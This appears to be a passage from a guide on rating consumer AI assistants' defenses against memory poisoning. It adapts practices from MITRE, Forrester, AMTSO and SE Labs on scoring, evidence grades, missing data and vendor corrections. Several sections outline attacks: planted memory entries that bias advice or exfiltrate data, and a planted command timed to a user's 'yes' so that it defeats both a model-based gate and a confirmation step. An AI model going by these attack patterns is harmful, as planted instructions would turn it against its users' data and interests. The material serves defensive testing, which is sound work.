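MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test corporate security products by imitating the methods of known hacking groups. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the products, which MITRE (2025) says lets organizations decide which ones fit their needs. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, an older page about the program, adds that testers look at how each vendor approaches detection "in their own way".

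Vendors have supplied the missing rankings themselves. Minutes after one round, a vendor emailed Forrester, a market research firm, to say that it had "dominated". Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that a vendor can reach a perfect score by publishing only the favorable parts of its results or by switching on settings that no real customer would use. Some products also raise many false alarms. According to MITRE, William Booth, who managed the evaluations, said after the 2024 round that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

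Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many practitioners struggle to interpret the evaluation results, partly because MITRE doesn't judge which outcomes indicate better performance.

An assessor can avoid some of this by stating which outcomes are better and for whom, without naming a winner. For example, a lower injection rate is better only if legitimate requests to remember still work.

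MITRE also depends on vendors to volunteer. The number taking part fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). MITRE's chief technology officer conceded that the team may have made the 2025 test too hard. An assessor can open ordinary accounts on consumer assistants without the vendor's help, so a vendor can't leave the comparison just by declining to take part.

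### Controls that act in sequence

Even if everyone accepts the weights, adding scores misrepresents how the protections work. A and B each have four points across gating and exfiltration hardening, so a total treats them as equal on those two criteria, even though the controls act in sequence. An attack must get past the gate and then find a way to send data out in order to steal it, but it only has to get past the gate to bias the assistant's advice.

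Suppose the failure rates of two more invented products are known, and each assistant always retrieves and follows what it has stored.

| | Attacks the gate lets through | Transfers the exit check lets through | Attacks that end in theft | Attacks that end in biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product C | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Product D | 90% | 10% | 9% | 90% |

Product D allows about a third as many thefts as product C but nearly twice as much biased advice. Adding the two failure rates would hide this difference, because they total 100% for both products. A single number can't accurately represent both harms, so an assessor with measured rates should report a separate result for each.

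### When one trick defeats several controls

Multiplying the failure rates, as the table does for theft, is valid only if the second rate covers just the attacks that got past the first control. The same condition applies to the rates for storage, retrieval and use.

Suppose a gate lets through 10% of attacks, and a confirmation step, tested separately, misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, or 10 successes in 1,000 attempts. But if the same model runs both controls, the same attack may get past both. A planted command that waits for the user to say "yes" can get past the model's judgment about what to save and also look like the user's confirmation. If the confirmation step misses 60% of the 100 attacks that get past the gate, 60 succeed. In the worst case, it misses all 100.

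Controls that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. A link check outside the model works the same way however persuasive the planted text is. So a model-based gate followed by such a check is probably safer against theft than two model-based controls with the same individual failure rates.

Testers of corporate security products have used two designs that help here. In its 2024 round, MITRE tested short groups of attack steps separately. As Forrester explains, this shows how well a product blocks each part of an attack, which a tester can't see if the product stops the whole attack at the start. PIVOT, which the British lab SE Labs announced in September 2026, instead follows complete attacks. It measures how far the attacker gets, according to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*.

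A memory rating needs tests of each control separately and tests of complete attacks. The separate tests show whether the later controls work at all, and the complete attacks show whether the controls fail together. If the separate failure rates multiply to 1% but 6% of complete attacks succeed, the controls share a weakness. The assessor can also report, as PIVOT does, where each attack stopped: before storage, before retrieval, before it affected an answer, or before data left the system.

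When the steps of an attack are tested separately, some look harmless and a good product may rightly allow them, as Forrester points out about MITRE's tests. For example, an assistant that sends an email containing a user's address may be carrying out a request, so a tester who checks only that step could mark down a product that would have recognized the whole attack.

### Grading the evidence behind each score

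Two scores of 3 can be based on very different evidence. The Daily Dot reported that a tick for a security audit in the EFF grid meant only that an audit had taken place in the past 12 months. Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, said a standard for top-quality audits was "impossible to define". He also defended the perfect score of the app Cryptocat while security experts kept pointing out its flaws.

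Grading the evidence for a memory control is easier than grading an audit, because the grade can describe what somebody did.

| Grade | What it requires | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A dated official page that describes the control | What the vendor promises |
| Observed once | One tester who saw the behavior on one account | That a control or a weakness existed that day |
| Repeatedly tested | Enough trials, accounts and wordings to give a rate with a margin of error | A rate for that version and plan |
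| Independently repeated | A second team that gets a compatible result with its own accounts and documents | A rate that doesn't depend on one team's methods |

As with tests of a single wording, a successful attack is good evidence of a weakness, while a failed one shows very little.

A high grade means the evidence is strong, not that the protection is good. For example, a gating score of 1 that two teams have reproduced is a well-established weakness. Here are the two products again, with invented grades.

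| Criterion | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | 3, repeatedly tested | 1, independently repeated |
| Visibility | 2, observed once | 4, repeatedly tested |
| Scope | 3, stated | 2, observed once |
| Provenance | 1, observed once | 2, observed once |
| Exfiltration hardening | 1, independently repeated | 3, repeatedly tested |
| Administrator policy | 4, stated | 1, stated |

Seven of A's 14 points are based only on the vendor's statements, compared with one of B's 13. If stated controls might not work at all, A's total is between 7 and 14, and B's is between 12 and 13. A's one-point lead therefore seems to justify testing its scope and administrator settings, but not buying it.

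The evidence grade should be kept separate from the score. Halving any score that is only stated, for instance, would turn A's stated 4 for administrator policy into a 2, the same as a thoroughly tested 2. A buyer should treat the two differently, because an afternoon of testing might confirm the 4, while the tested 2 is unlikely to rise until the vendor changes the product.

The margin of error should appear next to the score. An entry might read: "Gating 3, repeatedly tested. The product saved 0 of 60 planted entries (95% upper bound 4.9%) and 41 of 60 legitimate requests. Free plan, website, November 2 to 13, 2026." This is longer than "3 out of 4", but a reader can check it and tell when it is out of date.

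### Missing scores

Suppose nobody has tested A's provenance and the vendor's pages don't mention it. Its provenance score could be anything from 0 to 4. A's other five scores add up to 13, so its equal-weight total is between 13 and 17. B's total is 13, so the assessor can say, without guessing the missing score, that A at least ties with B.

With the freelancer's weights, A would score between 12 and 16 and B would score 19. B scores higher whatever A's provenance turns out to be, so the freelancer can choose without waiting for a test. If A's range had included B's score, the assessor should have reported that the evidence didn't show which assistant ranked higher.

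Two common shortcuts for handling a missing score give worse answers. Entering zero lowers a vendor's rating because of what its pages leave out. Averaging only the known scores can inflate the rating, so a vendor could improve its rating by making its weakest control hard to test. For example, A's five known scores average 2.6, which scales up to 15.6 across six criteria, but A would get only 14 if a test showed its provenance score to be 1.

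When ratings are presented, an untested product should have no color and no position. In 2018 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, reviewed one lab's comparison of security products. It found that the lab had placed an untested vendor on its ranking grid with a written explanation and a red arrow, which readers could mistake for a bad result.

According to Forrester, MITRE dropped one of its protection tests in 2025 because the attack was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administrative work, and it left that test blank for every product. The same rule suits a memory test that turns out to be ambiguous, since removing it only for the products that did badly would bias the comparison.

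### Corrections from vendors

Assessors make mistakes, and vendors are often the first to notice them. The most useful model for letting them respond is AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), since replaced by version 1.3. Testers who follow it must send vendors the test plan at least five business days before starting. Vendors that accept certain disclosure duties can check how the tester configured their product and publish comments on the results, and the tester may reply once to each comment. Testers may still include a vendor that objects.

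Vendors often choose not to use those rights. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) records a test of eight products in which only two vendors used them, and AMTSO still confirmed that the test complied.

Advance notice of a test doesn't carry over well to AI assistants, because a vendor that knows the date could tighten the filters on its own servers for a week. The standard forbids changing a product to influence a test, but outsiders couldn't see such a change. The standard does let testers announce a range of start dates up to three months long, and an assessor of assistants should use the full three months. The assessor can give vendors the method and the scales in advance, but not the planted documents or the names of the test accounts.

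The assessor should then send each vendor its own results, with the same evidence and deadline for all, and decide what to do next based on each vendor's reply.

| Vendor's reply | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| The tester used the wrong plan or setting | Checks the records, repeats the test if the vendor is right, and publishes both the old score and the new one |
| The vendor has fixed the weakness since the test | Keeps the dated score, notes the fix as "stated", and adds a new score after a retest |
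| The vendor has internal results that are better | Publishes them as "stated" unless an independent reviewer can examine them |
| The vendor disagrees with the criterion | Publishes the comment and a reply, and leaves the score alone |

Suppose A's vendor writes that it has added a link check, which should raise exfiltration hardening from 1 to 2. The entry would read "1, independently repeated; vendor states 2 since December 1", and the total would stay at 14 until somebody tested the check.

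Some odd results justify contacting the vendor before the tests are finished. In the standard's example, a product's detection rate drops from 90% to 0% in a month, which is more likely due to a broken setup than a real loss of protection. Testers got replies from Gemini that it couldn't form memories, although the setting was on. Google might have been able to explain this if asked.

Readers also need to know which vendors had a chance to dispute their results. In its 2018 review, AMTSO found that the lab hadn't made this clear, which may have given some products an advantage. The standard requires a note near the scores about any difference in vendors' chances to dispute them.

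A vendor's objection is hard to judge if only the assessor has seen the evidence. SE Labs plans to show the evidence behind PIVOT to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before it publishes the results in January 2027, according to Poireault. A similar arrangement would suit memory tests, because independent reviewers could examine the planted documents without the assessor publishing working attacks.

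None of these procedures guarantees a good test. AMTSO's *Reader beware when test results are used in marketing* says that someone could design a test to produce a chosen winner and still comply fully with the standard, although readers would be able to see how. It also describes vendors that submit a product with strong default settings and use the award to sell a weaker version. A vendor could easily use the rating of an assistant's business plan to promote the free plan in the same way, so the rating's title, not a footnote, should name the plan tested.
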